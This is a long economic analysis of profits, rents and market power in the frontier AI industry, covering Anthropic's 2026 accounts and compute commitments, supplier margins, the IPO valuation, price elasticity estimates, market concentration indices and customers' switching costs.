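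Most of that $13.9 billion went into research and staff, and the operating result depends on when the research computing is counted. Anthropic's 2025 computing bill was $7.33 billion, according to a Reuters report on a draft of the prospectus, cited in Dina (2026), *'We must pay Google the difference'*. About $5 billion of it fell in the second half of the year. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent roughly $6.5 billion on computing that did not serve customers. If the models on sale in early 2026 were developed in the previous six months, the computing for them cost at most $5 billion. Charging that sum instead of the $6.5 billion would turn the operating loss into a profit of more than $800 million, or about 5 percent of revenue. That is a respectable margin, but much lower than a monopolist would be expected to earn.

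### The third quarter and the price of short notice

Anthropic's results improved sharply in the spring and then slipped. The first column below comes from subtracting the second quarter from the half-year.

| 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue ($ billion) | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Operating result ($ billion) | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Adjusted operating margin | −13% | 19% | 15% |

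In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on computing, so each dollar of computing brought in about $2.08, up from less than 70 cents at the end of 2025. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that revenue grew by another 47 percent in the third quarter, but total operating costs rose faster, from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion.

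In its amended filing, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic gave two main reasons for its return to a loss. One was a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches donations. The other was $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than computing under multi-year ones. Anthropic didn't publish the price difference, but a premium of just 13 percent would have added about $575 million, slightly more than the entire operating loss of $567 million.

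Some of that premium is an ordinary charge for flexibility, because a supplier that rents out chips for a few months has to find another customer afterwards. The rest is a scarcity rent, which Anthropic paid to whoever had spare chips. On its older multi-year contracts, Anthropic may be the one receiving the rent, as with the invented developer's early chip lease, and the saving may explain part of its second-quarter profit.

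That quarter was the only profitable one of the last seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Operating losses since the start of 2024 total about $12.3 billion: $3.0 billion in 2024, $8.1 billion in 2025 and $1.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Judged by income alone, Anthropic has not yet earned its owners a normal return, let alone an above-normal one.

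### Promises worth $900 billion

The contracts Anthropic has signed for future computing are far larger than all of these sums. Press reports published within a few weeks of each other gave very different totals, mostly because they included different things. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, for example, includes up to $150 billion of deals that were still under negotiation, while others include only the cloud contracts.

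| Report | Total ($ billion) | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Dina, September 29 | 518 | Deals with six partners in a draft prospectus |
| Parekh, October 21 | 750 | A draft, with deals still under negotiation |
| Kahn, October 26 | At least 475 | Cloud computing only |
| Kahn, October 26 | Up to 750 | Cloud computing and chip leases |
| Tully, October 27 | 630 | Seven contracts for services and equipment |
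| Amended filing, November 2 | 895.4 | All purchases and leases, including some from after September |
| Amended filing, November 10 | 900.9 | Comparable commitments, updated |

The November totals are the best to use because they come from the company and cover everything with a fixed price, but they are not exact. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), about $213.8 billion of the first November total depends on conditions or comes with a right to terminate, which leaves around $680 billion that Anthropic can't easily get out of. Anthropic also expects to pay a further $150 billion to $175 billion under contracts without fixed dollar amounts, so the full bill could exceed $1 trillion.

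Anthropic's payments for computing stretch to 2045. It expects to incur $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026 and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That is about $117 billion a year after the first year. If computing took the same share of revenue as in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic would need sales of roughly $240 billion a year to support that spending, three and a half times its annualized third-quarter sales.

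In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted future sales, around a hundredth of what it has since agreed to spend. Usage-based sales make up about 80 percent of its revenue, and many of the customers behind them can leave with little or no notice. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company plans for a growth rate near the bottom tenth of what it thinks possible, so that it can pay its bills even if demand disappoints.

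The mismatch changes what counts as a normal return. A company that owes hundreds of billions of dollars whatever its customers do is a risky investment, and its owners would need a high return in good years to compensate for the chance of ruin. A supplier with a guaranteed buyer faces less risk and needs a lower return. The same 30 percent margin could therefore be a fair reward for Anthropic and partly a rent for a cloud provider. Suppliers still bear some of the risk, because a guarantee from Anthropic is worth only as much as Anthropic can pay. The chip company Broadcom has taken on more risk by guaranteeing $29 billion of debt for a venture that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic.

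### OpenAI and the suppliers

OpenAI has published no prospectus, but the writer Ed Zitron made its audited 2025 accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them. According to Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI took in $13.07 billion and spent $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Its net loss was $60.4 billion, and the gap between its operating and net losses has much the same cause as Anthropic's. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic lost about $29 billion on operations in 2025, on revenue of less than $18 billion.

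Close to half of OpenAI's spending, about $17 billion, went to Microsoft, one of its largest investors. These payments are hard to classify. They could be a fair price for computing or a scarcity rent on chips, and some of the money might be an indirect return on Microsoft's investment. Microsoft and another shareholder, the Japanese investment company SoftBank, also supplied about 9 percent of OpenAI's revenue. Anthropic has similar ties to cloud companies. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, counts at least $269 billion that Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft for computing, and nearly half of its sales go through those companies' cloud marketplaces. If a cloud company that owns part of a lab raises its prices, the lab's profit falls and the cloud company's rises, so one firm's accounts can't show how much surplus the two earn together.

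The chip companies were making far more money well before the shortage of 2026. Nvidia reported an operating profit of $81.5 billion on revenue of $130.5 billion for the year to January 2025. Its after-tax profit was $72.9 billion, nearly as much as its year-end shareholders' equity of $79.3 billion. That comparison overstates the return on capital because Nvidia had already written off the research behind its chips. But even with its last five years of research spending, about $38 billion, added to the capital, the return is over 60 percent, several times what most investors could earn elsewhere.

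The other suppliers' returns are less clearly abnormal. TSMC had an operating margin of 46 percent in 2024, but its factories are very expensive, and its return on shareholders' equity was about 30 percent. The Korean memory maker SK Hynix had an operating margin of 35 percent in 2024 after losing 24 percent of its revenue in 2023, so its margin over the two years was about 16 percent. In the memory business, as with Marshall's solid firms, profits in good years partly make up for losses in bad ones. Amazon's cloud division had an operating margin of 37 percent in 2024, but most of its work was ordinary computing, and the profit also has to compensate those who paid for the data centres.

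| Layer | Company and period | Operating margin | Return above normal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, year to January 2025 | 62% | Yes, by a wide margin |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC, 2024 | 46% | Yes |
| Memory | SK Hynix, 2024 | 35% | In that year; much less clearly over several |
| Cloud | Amazon Web Services, 2024 | 37% | Probably, but mostly not from AI |
| Frontier labs | OpenAI, 2025 | −160% | No |
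| Frontier labs | Anthropic, 2025 | −176% | No |
| Frontier labs | Anthropic, January–September 2026 | −4% | Not yet |
| Firms that use AI | | No separate figures | Unknown |

The supplier figures are older than Anthropic's, so they are of little use for judging how far the 2026 shortage has raised chip rents. They also combine everything a company sells, and no one can tell from a margin whether Nvidia earns it through better engineering, scarce supply or customers who can't switch suppliers.

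### What the share price adds

Company accounts record past earnings, while a share price reflects what buyers expect. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) puts the value of the whole company at $1.5 trillion at the start of trading. The share price briefly valued Anthropic at over $2 trillion and closed the first day at just over $97, which valued it at roughly $1.7 trillion.

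According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had raised about $141 billion before its listing and still had $131 billion of it. A normal return of 10 percent a year on $141 billion would be about $14 billion. To justify a price of $1.5 trillion at the same rate, Anthropic would have to earn $150 billion a year forever, or $75 billion a year if its profits then grew by 5 percent annually. In the third quarter of 2026, its adjusted operating profit was running at about $10 billion a year. Investors must therefore expect profits several times larger than both today's profits and a normal return on the money raised.

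But investors who bought at $83 expect only a normal return. The surplus has already gone to those who held shares or notes before the price rose, such as the founders, staff and early investors. Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic's notes between 2023 and 2025. Even if all of Anthropic's future profit is rent, someone who buys a share tomorrow won't collect any of it, because the share price already includes it.

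Valuations have the same selection problem as the winner's accounts in the five-lab race. Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation is about 10.6 times the $141 billion it raised. If ten other groups had each spent $141 billion and ended with nothing, the investors in all eleven would together have lost a little money.

That argument is much stronger for the early investment than for the late investment. Anthropic raised $65 billion of the $141 billion in May 2026, in a round that reportedly valued it at $965 billion. Investors in that round were no longer betting on one lab out of eleven, and their stakes gained about 50% within six months. Some of that gain rewarded a real risk, since Anthropic could have done badly over the summer, but it is still a very good return for six months.

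The price itself is an unreliable measure. On the first day of trading, the shares fell from $114.99 to about $95 within hours, cutting the company's value by roughly $350 billion, more than twice what it had raised before the listing. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, had estimated its value at $1.42 trillion, or $1.27 trillion if its spending on computing passed $600 billion before 2031 without enough revenue to match. Part of the price may also be a bet on the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to "close the loop", with Anthropic expecting to lose to its rivals if it fails. A buyer who agrees is paying for a chance at a future monopoly, which would not show up in today's profits.

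Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it has to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a stated public purpose. If it gives up profit for that purpose, its accounts and share price will understate what it could earn from its market position.

### Whether the surplus passes the labs by

In *Three theses on AI value capture*, the economists Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo think that investors are making the wrong bet. They describe the labs as caught between customers who can switch at once and suppliers with monopolies in their own layers. They expect the surplus to go to hardware makers and to firms that reorganise their work around AI, rather than to the labs.

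Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that rival labs and cheap open-weight models limit what any lab can charge, because business customers can switch easily. A company's software sends text to the model and receives text back, so changing provider takes little more than a new setting. Customers also don't have to persuade their friends to move with them, as Facebook users do. Garicano and Saa-Requejo accept that a lab may still make a profit on its current model, but think it must then spend the money on the next one or fall behind. They compare this with EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI spent its revenue from the scanner on trying to stay ahead, and by 1980 it needed a rescue.

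Anthropic's third quarter fits this pattern. Its revenue rose $5.4 billion from the second quarter, but its spending rose $6.9 billion, and a large part of its costs went to whoever could supply chips at short notice. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million. In the same period SpaceX, which charges Anthropic $1.25 billion a month for computing, made its first profit as a public company, which Parekh attributes to its AI business.

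The longer record fits less well with the claim that chip owners capture all the new value. Anthropic spent about $1.60 on computing for every dollar of revenue in 2025, and 55 cents in the first half of 2026. If the claim were true, chip owners would have raised their prices until that share stopped falling. Garicano and Saa-Requejo wrote before the second quarter ended, when Anthropic expected an operating profit of about $559 million for the quarter, but it made $974 million. They also cited a report that Anthropic would return to losses later in the year, and it did.

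Their account of the suppliers also has a gap. They argue that Nvidia and TSMC want the market to grow, so the two companies charge much less for advanced chips than buyers would pay and ration the supply instead. Nvidia's margins show that it earns a great deal, but if this argument is right, part of the scarcity rent goes to the buyers who get chips at the contract price. Those buyers include the cloud companies, and labs with long contracts can also share in the rent.

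The accounts support the claim that chip makers have earned more from AI than the labs have, but they don't show that the labs' share must stay small. That depends on whether Anthropic can let its research spending grow more slowly than its revenue without losing its customers. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think it can't. The investors who value it at $1.5 trillion are betting that it can, or that it will get so far ahead that this no longer matters.

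The other half of the claim, about the firms that use AI, is the hardest to check. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that intelligence is rarely what holds an organisation back. A tax office could already use AI to flag suspicious returns, but each adverse decision would still need a legal justification and might face an appeal. A slightly better model wouldn't change that. They compare this with the $27 billion that the United States spent, starting in 2009, to put hospital records on computers. More than a decade later, doctors were spending about half their day on those records. On this view, the ability to reorganise work is the scarce resource, and the rent should go to the firms that have it.

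Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent in September 2026, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending around nine times as much. Many of them can leave at short notice, so they presumably expect to gain at least what they pay. No company's accounts show how much more than that they gain. A customer that saves $5 million with $1 million of tokens reports only lower costs, combined with the effects of everything else it did that year.

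The customer may not keep the savings either. Garicano and Saa-Requejo's reasoning about the labs also applies to the firms that use them. If a hundred law firms learn to draft contracts at half the cost, competition will push down their fees, and their clients will get the surplus. A law firm keeps the gain only while its rivals are slower to learn, so the gain is a quasi-rent, like the labs' own. Firms keep the gain longer if they are protected by a licence, private data or an organisation that others can't copy, but those firms would have earned a rent from almost any new technology.

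## What prices, usage and market shares show about market power

A seller has market power if it can keep its price well above its running costs without losing most of its customers to a rival. A lab's accounts record what its customers paid, but not whether they could easily have switched to another seller. Economists look for signs of market power in prices, in how buyers respond to them, and in how sales are divided among firms. In frontier AI these signs conflict, partly because each set of figures covers a different part of the market.

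Most of the detailed evidence comes from two marketplaces. OpenRouter lets programmers send requests to hundreds of models through one account, and Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, sells companies access to a smaller selection. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines OpenRouter's published prices and token counts with Azure's records of which models its business customers used from July 2023 to June 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Microsoft and one at both Boston University and Amazon. Microsoft and Amazon both sell access to models, and each has invested in a lab that the study covers. Three of the four researchers published a new version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026, using only the OpenRouter data. The journal's managing editor posted its abstract (Taylor, 2026), which leaves out the earlier estimates of how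 buyers respond to price.

Neither marketplace is typical. OpenRouter handles just under 1 percent of the inference market, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). Its customers, mostly app developers, all signed up for a tool that makes switching easy, and nearly half of its recent tokens were used for programming. Azure has larger and more established customers, but nearly all the widely used models it offered during the study came from OpenAI. OpenRouter's data therefore probably overstate how readily an ordinary company changes supplier, and Azure's data show little about movement between labs.

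### Falling prices and lasting premiums

The price of a given level of ability has fallen sharply. Demirer and colleagues found that matching GPT-4 cost about a thousandth as much after two years. Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. The decline is much smaller in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), whose quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, or by roughly half each year.

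These figures differ mainly because they measure different things. The thousandfold drop is in the lowest price of 2023-level quality, and most customers no longer buy that quality. Demirer and colleagues measured ability with an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis builds from eight standard tests. GPT-4 scores 0.24 on it, while the median token on OpenRouter came from a model scoring 0.30 in January 2025 and 0.44 by the end of the year. Customers spent their savings on better models, so the average price they paid hardly changed. It stayed near $1 per million input tokens and between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens.

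Falling prices don't show that market power is weak, because costs have been falling too. If a lab cuts its price from $30 to $3 while its running cost falls from $15 to $0.30, its margin rises from 50 to 90 percent. Of the three causes of the price decline named in the 2026 version of the Demirer study, as quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, only competition reduces margins. The other two are better model design and more efficient hardware and serving.

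The labs also rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. Weighted by use, closed models changed price in 0.9 percent of weeks on OpenRouter, compared with 10.5 percent for open-weight models. Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet at the same price as its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If a lab finds cheaper ways to run a model and doesn't cut the price, it keeps the savings until customers switch to a better model, either its own or a rival's.

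The strongest sign of market power in the OpenRouter data is the price gap between closed and open-weight models. Demirer and colleagues compared 152 models and found that open-weight ones cost about 90 percent less than closed ones with the same score. Closed labs still kept most of the business. Demirer and colleagues describe the open-weight share as consistently under 30 percent of tokens, although their own weekly series rose from 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August before falling back to 25 percent in December. If closed labs can charge around ten times as much as apparently equal rivals and keep most of the market, they must have something that customers value or can't easily give up.

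Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations for the premium. The tests may miss real differences in quality, in which case part of the premium is innovation profit or the cost of a better product. Or customers may distrust open-weight models because of weaker brands, privacy worries or poor support. Some of that distrust is reasonable, since a bank may well pay more for a supplier it can hold responsible. The rest leads to a premium like that for a branded painkiller over an identical generic, which is closer to monopoly rent.

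The strongest evidence of competition is the number of sellers. The number of developers selling language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. The OECD uses the term "economic frontier" for the models that offer the most ability at each price. Over the past three years, the number of developers with a model on this frontier has risen from two to eight, and each usually stays there for only a few months. But a mediocre model can be on the frontier if no better model is as cheap, so the count doesn't mean that eight firms compete for customers who need the most capable models.

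For those customers, prices have behaved differently. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates from 62 milestone prices between 2020 and 2026 that the price of the cheapest class of models halved every 1.1 years and the price of the middle class every 1.5 years. Flagship prices showed almost no steady decline. The flagship result rests on only 12 prices, and Du sorts models into classes partly by price, so a flagship that becomes much cheaper tends to drop out of the flagship class.

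Du attributes the high flagship prices largely to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for its o1 model in late 2024, and in early 2025 DeepSeek offered a reasoning model, R1, for 55 cents. Du concludes that OpenAI's premium reflected market power rather than cost, since nobody could profitably sell reasoning at 55 cents if it were inherently expensive. That doesn't quite follow, because DeepSeek may have found a cheaper way to run its model. Du credits the general fall in costs to better software and model design, not cheaper chips. The episode shows that a large premium on a new ability can attract a far cheaper competitor within months, as the Schumpeterian account predicts.

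More recent figures from ordinary businesses show that prices are under pressure but a premium remains. Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, found that American businesses paid 68 cents per million tokens in September 2026, down 41 percent from $1.15 in March (Roytburg 2026, *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*). Part of the drop came from price cuts, including an 80 percent cut to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and part from customers moving to cheaper models. Frontier models' share of usage fell from about 53 percent in early August to 45 percent a month later. Only 3.6 percent of the businesses used open-weight or Chinese models.

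Anthropic's customers were paying 90 cents per million tokens, nearly double the 48 cents that OpenAI's were paying. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, thinks that Anthropic "probably has some pricing power" but that OpenAI is reducing it by winning a growing share of tokens on price. The two companies' customers buy different mixes of models, so changes over time are more informative than the gap between the averages. Anthropic's average price jumped when it launched Fable 5, as OpenAI's did when it launched Sol in July, but both increases later faded, which looks more like innovation profit than monopoly rent.

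### How buyers respond to price

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. It determines the margin of a single seller that sets its price to earn as much as possible:

(P − c) / P = 1 / ε

Here P is the price, c is the cost of producing one more unit, and ε is the elasticity. Suppose such a seller charges $10 for something that costs $5 to produce, and sells 100 units for a profit of $500. If the elasticity is 2, raising the price to $10.10 cuts sales to 98 units and profit to $499.80. Lowering it to $9.90 raises sales to 102 units but also cuts profit to $499.80. The best price is $10, and the margin is half of it, which matches the formula. When buyers respond less to price, the seller can charge more.

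Demirer and colleagues' preferred estimate of the elasticity is 1.11, which in the formula gives a margin of 90 percent, or a price ten times the cost. Such a margin would mean enormous market power, but the estimate comes entirely from open-weight models and measures how customers choose between companies that host the same model, so it doesn't apply to Anthropic or OpenAI. Closed models couldn't be used for this kind of estimate because every host charges nearly the same price for them.

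The method tracks each host's daily sales of each model. When one host of a DeepSeek model changes its price relative to the model's other hosts, the method measures how its token sales change relative to theirs. Because the weights are identical, differences in model quality can't distort the comparison. The identical weights also make the margin of 90 percent implausible. At least ten companies hosted each of 14 open-weight models in late 2025. If one of them charged ten times its costs, another with spare chips could charge half as much and still take in five times what it spent.

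The estimate may be too low because customers can take days or weeks to notice a price change, while a sensible host sets its price with next year's customers in mind. Hosts may also raise prices when they are busy, which would make high prices appear to go with high sales. But OpenRouter's software sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, which would exaggerate how much customers care about price. The estimate has a standard error of 0.22, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.5. At 1.5 the formula gives a margin of about two thirds of the price, and below 1 it gives a margin larger than the price, which is impossible.

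The estimate is more useful for thinking about demand for AI as a whole. A customer who leaves one host can buy the same model from another, but a customer who stops using AI has no such substitute. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect total demand to respond less to price than sales at a single host do, with an overall elasticity below one in the short run. If every token became 10 percent cheaper, use would grow by less than 10 percent and total spending would fall. They say the response could be much larger over several years, as firms find more uses for AI.

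An overall elasticity of demand below one would be good evidence against a monopoly or a cartel. A single seller of all AI could then raise its price, collect more revenue and spend less on chips, so it would keep raising the price until buyers responded more strongly. If labs aren't doing that, they must be worried about losing customers to one another or about how customers would respond in the longer run.

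In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) estimated a much lower elasticity, about 0.06, from 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. When they plotted each model's price against its total use, a 10 percent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. They concluded that demand is relatively insensitive to price and that closed labs keep pricing power for important work. The researchers work at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z. OpenRouter earns a fee on what its customers spend across many models, so it has an interest in their other main conclusion, that no single model will serve everyone.

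The trendline in their chart is not a demand curve, because each point is a different product. A demand curve shows how much of one product people would buy at different prices. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $1.96 per million tokens, while Alibaba's Qwen 2 7B, a small, old model, cost 5 cents. Customers used the Claude model about 9,000 times as much. If both points were on one demand curve, Alibaba could multiply its sales by 9,000 by raising its price 38-fold. Better models cost more and are used more, which hides the effect of price. The near-zero slope is therefore compatible with buyers being very sensitive to price or hardly caring about it.

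Anthropic's accounts also allow a rough estimate of the elasticity from the margin. By Kahn's figure, serving customers cost $2.4 billion of Anthropic's $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, which leaves a margin of 85 percent over serving costs. A seller maximizing this year's profit would choose that margin if the elasticity were about 1.2. If all of Anthropic's spending on sales, marketing and partnerships also rose in proportion to its sales, the margin would be 66 percent and the elasticity about 1.5. At these elasticities, a 10 percent price increase would reduce Anthropic's sales by only 12 to 15 percent, which seems low for a company with several close rivals.

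The shortage of chips probably accounts for part of this. When Anthropic doesn't have enough computing to serve everyone, taking on one more customer means renting chips at short notice or turning another customer away, and either costs much more than the average request. The margin on that customer is then smaller than the margin in Anthropic's accounts, and some of what looks like power over customers is a scarcity rent on its older leases.

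### Concentration and the choice of market

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a standard measure of market concentration, is the sum of firms' squared percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and four firms with equal shares score 4 × 25² = 2,500. Squaring gives large firms most of the weight, so the score is still fairly accurate when data on the smallest firms is missing.

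Aigazine puts Anthropic's share of large companies' language model use in late 2025 at 40 percent, OpenAI's at 27 percent, Google's at 21 percent and Meta's at 8 percent. The squares of these shares sum to 2,834, and the remaining 4 percent can add at most 16, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is between 2,834 and 2,850. A market with three and a half equal firms would be about as concentrated.

Earlier figures come from the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which surveyed more than 150 technical leaders for the *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* by Tully, Das and colleagues (2025). Menlo Ventures' *Change in Enterprise LLM API Market Share* gives OpenAI 50 percent at the end of 2023, which alone adds 2,500 to the concentration index. By mid-2025 Anthropic had 32 percent, OpenAI 25, Google 20, Meta 9 and DeepSeek 1, for an index of 2,131 before counting smaller firms. Concentration therefore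 seems to have fallen as OpenAI lost its lead and then risen as Anthropic built one, although the late-2025 survey questioned different people. Menlo's surveys may also be biased, since TechBriefly (2025) describes the firm as a substantial investor in Anthropic, which had the largest share.

A survey by another investor, a16z, whose staff worked on the OpenRouter token study, put OpenAI first instead, with about 56 percent of large companies' spending on AI labs at some point after May 2025. That share alone adds 3,136 to the index. Menlo asked about models that companies build into their own software, where Anthropic is strong, while a16z's measure of spending probably also includes subscriptions to products such as ChatGPT.

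Du finds much less concentration, with a score that falls steadily from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,290 in early 2025 and 2,086 a year later. OpenAI's share drops from 65 to 34 percent, while DeepSeek's rises from zero to 13 percent within 18 months. Menlo put DeepSeek's share of the business market at 1 percent in mid-2025. Du had no data on sales volumes and used proxies for market shares without giving a source for them, so the exact scores deserve little trust. Still, DeepSeek could well be an important competitor in a world market that includes China and individual users, even if few large Western companies use it.

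| Market | Period | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Models that large companies build into software (Menlo Ventures) | End of 2023 | At least 2,500 |
| The same | Mid-2025 | At least 2,131 |
| Large companies' use of models (Aigazine) | Late 2025 | About 2,840 |
| Large companies' spending on labs (a16z) | After May 2025 | At least 3,136 |
| Language models in general, by proxy (Du) | Early 2023 | 4,558 |
| The same | Early 2026 | 2,086 |
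| Programming on OpenRouter (Demirer and colleagues) | 2025 | 3,000–5,000 |
| Translation on OpenRouter (Demirer and colleagues) | 2025 | Nearly 8,000 |
| Graphics chips, which train and run AI (OECD) | 2023 | At least 8,100 |

Splitting a market by use raises the concentration score. If one firm sold all the AI for programming and another sold all the AI for translation, and the two uses were equally large, each use would score 10,000 on its own and the two together would score 5,000. On OpenRouter, the score for most individual uses is well above the score for all of them combined. Which score matters depends on what the buyer can substitute. A translation agency gains nothing from a rival AI supplier whose models are only good at writing code, unless that supplier could quickly produce a good translator as well.

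An index taken at one moment also doesn't show how often the leader changes. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 accounted for about 60 percent of its use, yet none of them existed in February. Anthropic's share reached 50 percent early in the year, Google's reached just over 40 percent by the middle, and xAI took a large part of both companies' business after launching a cheap coding model in August. Among large corporate customers, OpenAI's 50 percent share in 2023 and Anthropic's 40 percent share in 2025 give fairly similar scores, even though the leader changed. If leadership keeps rotating like this, a high score may reflect a series of temporary advantages, each earning innovation profit.

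But turnover among models is a poor guide to turnover among firms. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it became the most popular model because customers moved to it from Anthropic's own Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose use fell by almost exactly as much as use of the new model rose. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash lost hardly any usage.

Only the narrowest of the other markets has a score in the same range as the one for chips. Nvidia had about 90 percent of the market for graphics chips in 2023, according to figures that the OECD cites, and the top three cloud companies had 74 percent of theirs. The OECD judges, as the company accounts suggested, that the sale of models looks contested and that the risk of entrenched power is greater among the suppliers. It also warns that the labs' position could become more entrenched if cloud companies favour their own models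 or if the best models go only to selected customers.

### Whether customers can leave

Customers may stay with a supplier for three different reasons. The product may be the best one for them. It may be good enough that switching isn't worth the trouble, which economists attribute to switching costs, or to inertia when the obstacle is mostly habit. Or the product may have become valuable because many other people use it, as with a telephone network, which economists call a network effect. Switching costs help a firm keep its existing customers, but a network effect also attracts new ones, so it can turn a lead into a lasting monopoly.

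In any given month, more than half of the companies on Azure used only one model, though the share using several rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to nearly half two years later. Most of the companies using several still sent over 90 percent of their requests to one model, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as a sign that they were trying out alternatives. Sticking with one model is compatible with all three reasons, because a company that tests four models and chooses the best one for its work can have the same usage pattern as one that can't be bothered to switch.

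Many companies have a second supplier. In a panel of about 1,000 medium-sized and large companies cited by a16z, around 85 percent use OpenAI and nearly 55 percent use Anthropic, so at least roughly 40 percent must use both. These companies have already completed the contracts and security checks that slow the approval of a new supplier, which limits what either lab can charge them.

Aubakirova and colleagues grouped OpenRouter customers by the month they first used a model and tracked how many kept using it. About 40 percent of those who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using it five months later, as were about 40 percent of those who started using Gemini 2.5 Pro in June. Customers who started using these models later left much faster. The researchers call this the "glass slipper" effect, in which a new model is the first to solve some customers' problem, and those customers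 build their software around it and stay.

The same figures also suggest that leaving is easy. Even in the most loyal groups, about 60 percent of users had left after five months, though some had probably moved to a newer model from the same lab. Several groups of DeepSeek users left and then returned, which makes little sense if switching is hard. Early users may also differ from later ones from the start, because people who try a model in its first month have often been waiting for what it does. In that case they stay because the model suits their needs, and they would leave for any model that suited them better.

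None of this evidence suggests a strong network effect. Such an effect should have drawn new business customers to OpenAI, the early leader, but its share of them halved in under two years. On OpenRouter, xAI won a large share within weeks of launching its coding model. In theory, users' data could help a leading developer stay ahead, but Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, think companies have so far been too wary of sharing their data for this to happen. They also point out that OpenAI's attempt at an app store for customised chatbots failed, and that plug-ins for Claude are too slight to lock users in. That leaves inertia and preference as reasons for customers to stay with a provider, and neither has been strong enough to prevent large shifts in market share.

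Narayanan and Kapur expect this to change, because they think selling tokens is a bad business. They argue that the Bertrand model of price wars fits today's labs because several labs have similar models and costs, customers can check quality on public tests, and software that sits between customers and labs makes it easy to switch models. They expect price competition to leave little profit for those who built the infrastructure, as they say it did in railways and aviation. Their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar instead blames regulation for the railways' low returns.

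Two parts of this argument are weaker than the rest. The models are not as interchangeable as Narayanan and Kapur suggest, since Demirer and colleagues found that customers favour different models for different uses, and customers have paid Anthropic nearly twice as much per token as OpenAI. Their estimate that labs selling only tokens would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year also seems too high, because it assumes that a net margin of 5 percent must pay back $4 trillion to $8 trillion of investment over five years. Net margin is what remains after subtracting the wear on equipment, so it already accounts for the cost of that investment.

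Even if the estimate is too high, the labs have good reason to sell more than tokens. Narayanan and Kapur describe them as moving "up the stack", from bare models to products and services that are harder to replace. A coding assistant such as Claude Code, or a company-wide assistant that remembers years of documents and conversations, accumulates information that a rival would have to rebuild. Long contracts and spending commitments also make it harder for customers to leave, and Microsoft and Google can bundle AI with office software that their customers already buy. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Tag, which Narayanan and Kapur consider perhaps the first major product designed to work like a digital employee. They argue that a company would in effect be unable to stop using such an assistant if it became the main store of the company's working knowledge.

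These are switching costs too. A company's stored documents make it harder for that company to leave its assistant but have no effect on other companies. Switching costs could still produce large monopoly rents, because a lab could compete hard for new customers and then charge them more once they depended on it. Office and business software has worked this way for decades, and Narayanan and Kapur put its gross margins at 75 percent or more.

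A change in how labs charge would be an early sign of that kind of power. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in September 2026 that she would like large customers to pay for completed work instead of tokens. Competition tends to push the price of a token towards its cost, whereas a fee per finished task can reflect what the task is worth to the customer. Companies with a good alternative would resist a fee far above the cost of the tokens. Narayanan and Kapur doubt that labs can charge this way soon, because nobody can reliably measure outcomes and a lab paid for each customer complaint it resolves would be tempted to close complaints without fixing them.

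## What measurements of compute, research and catch-up time show

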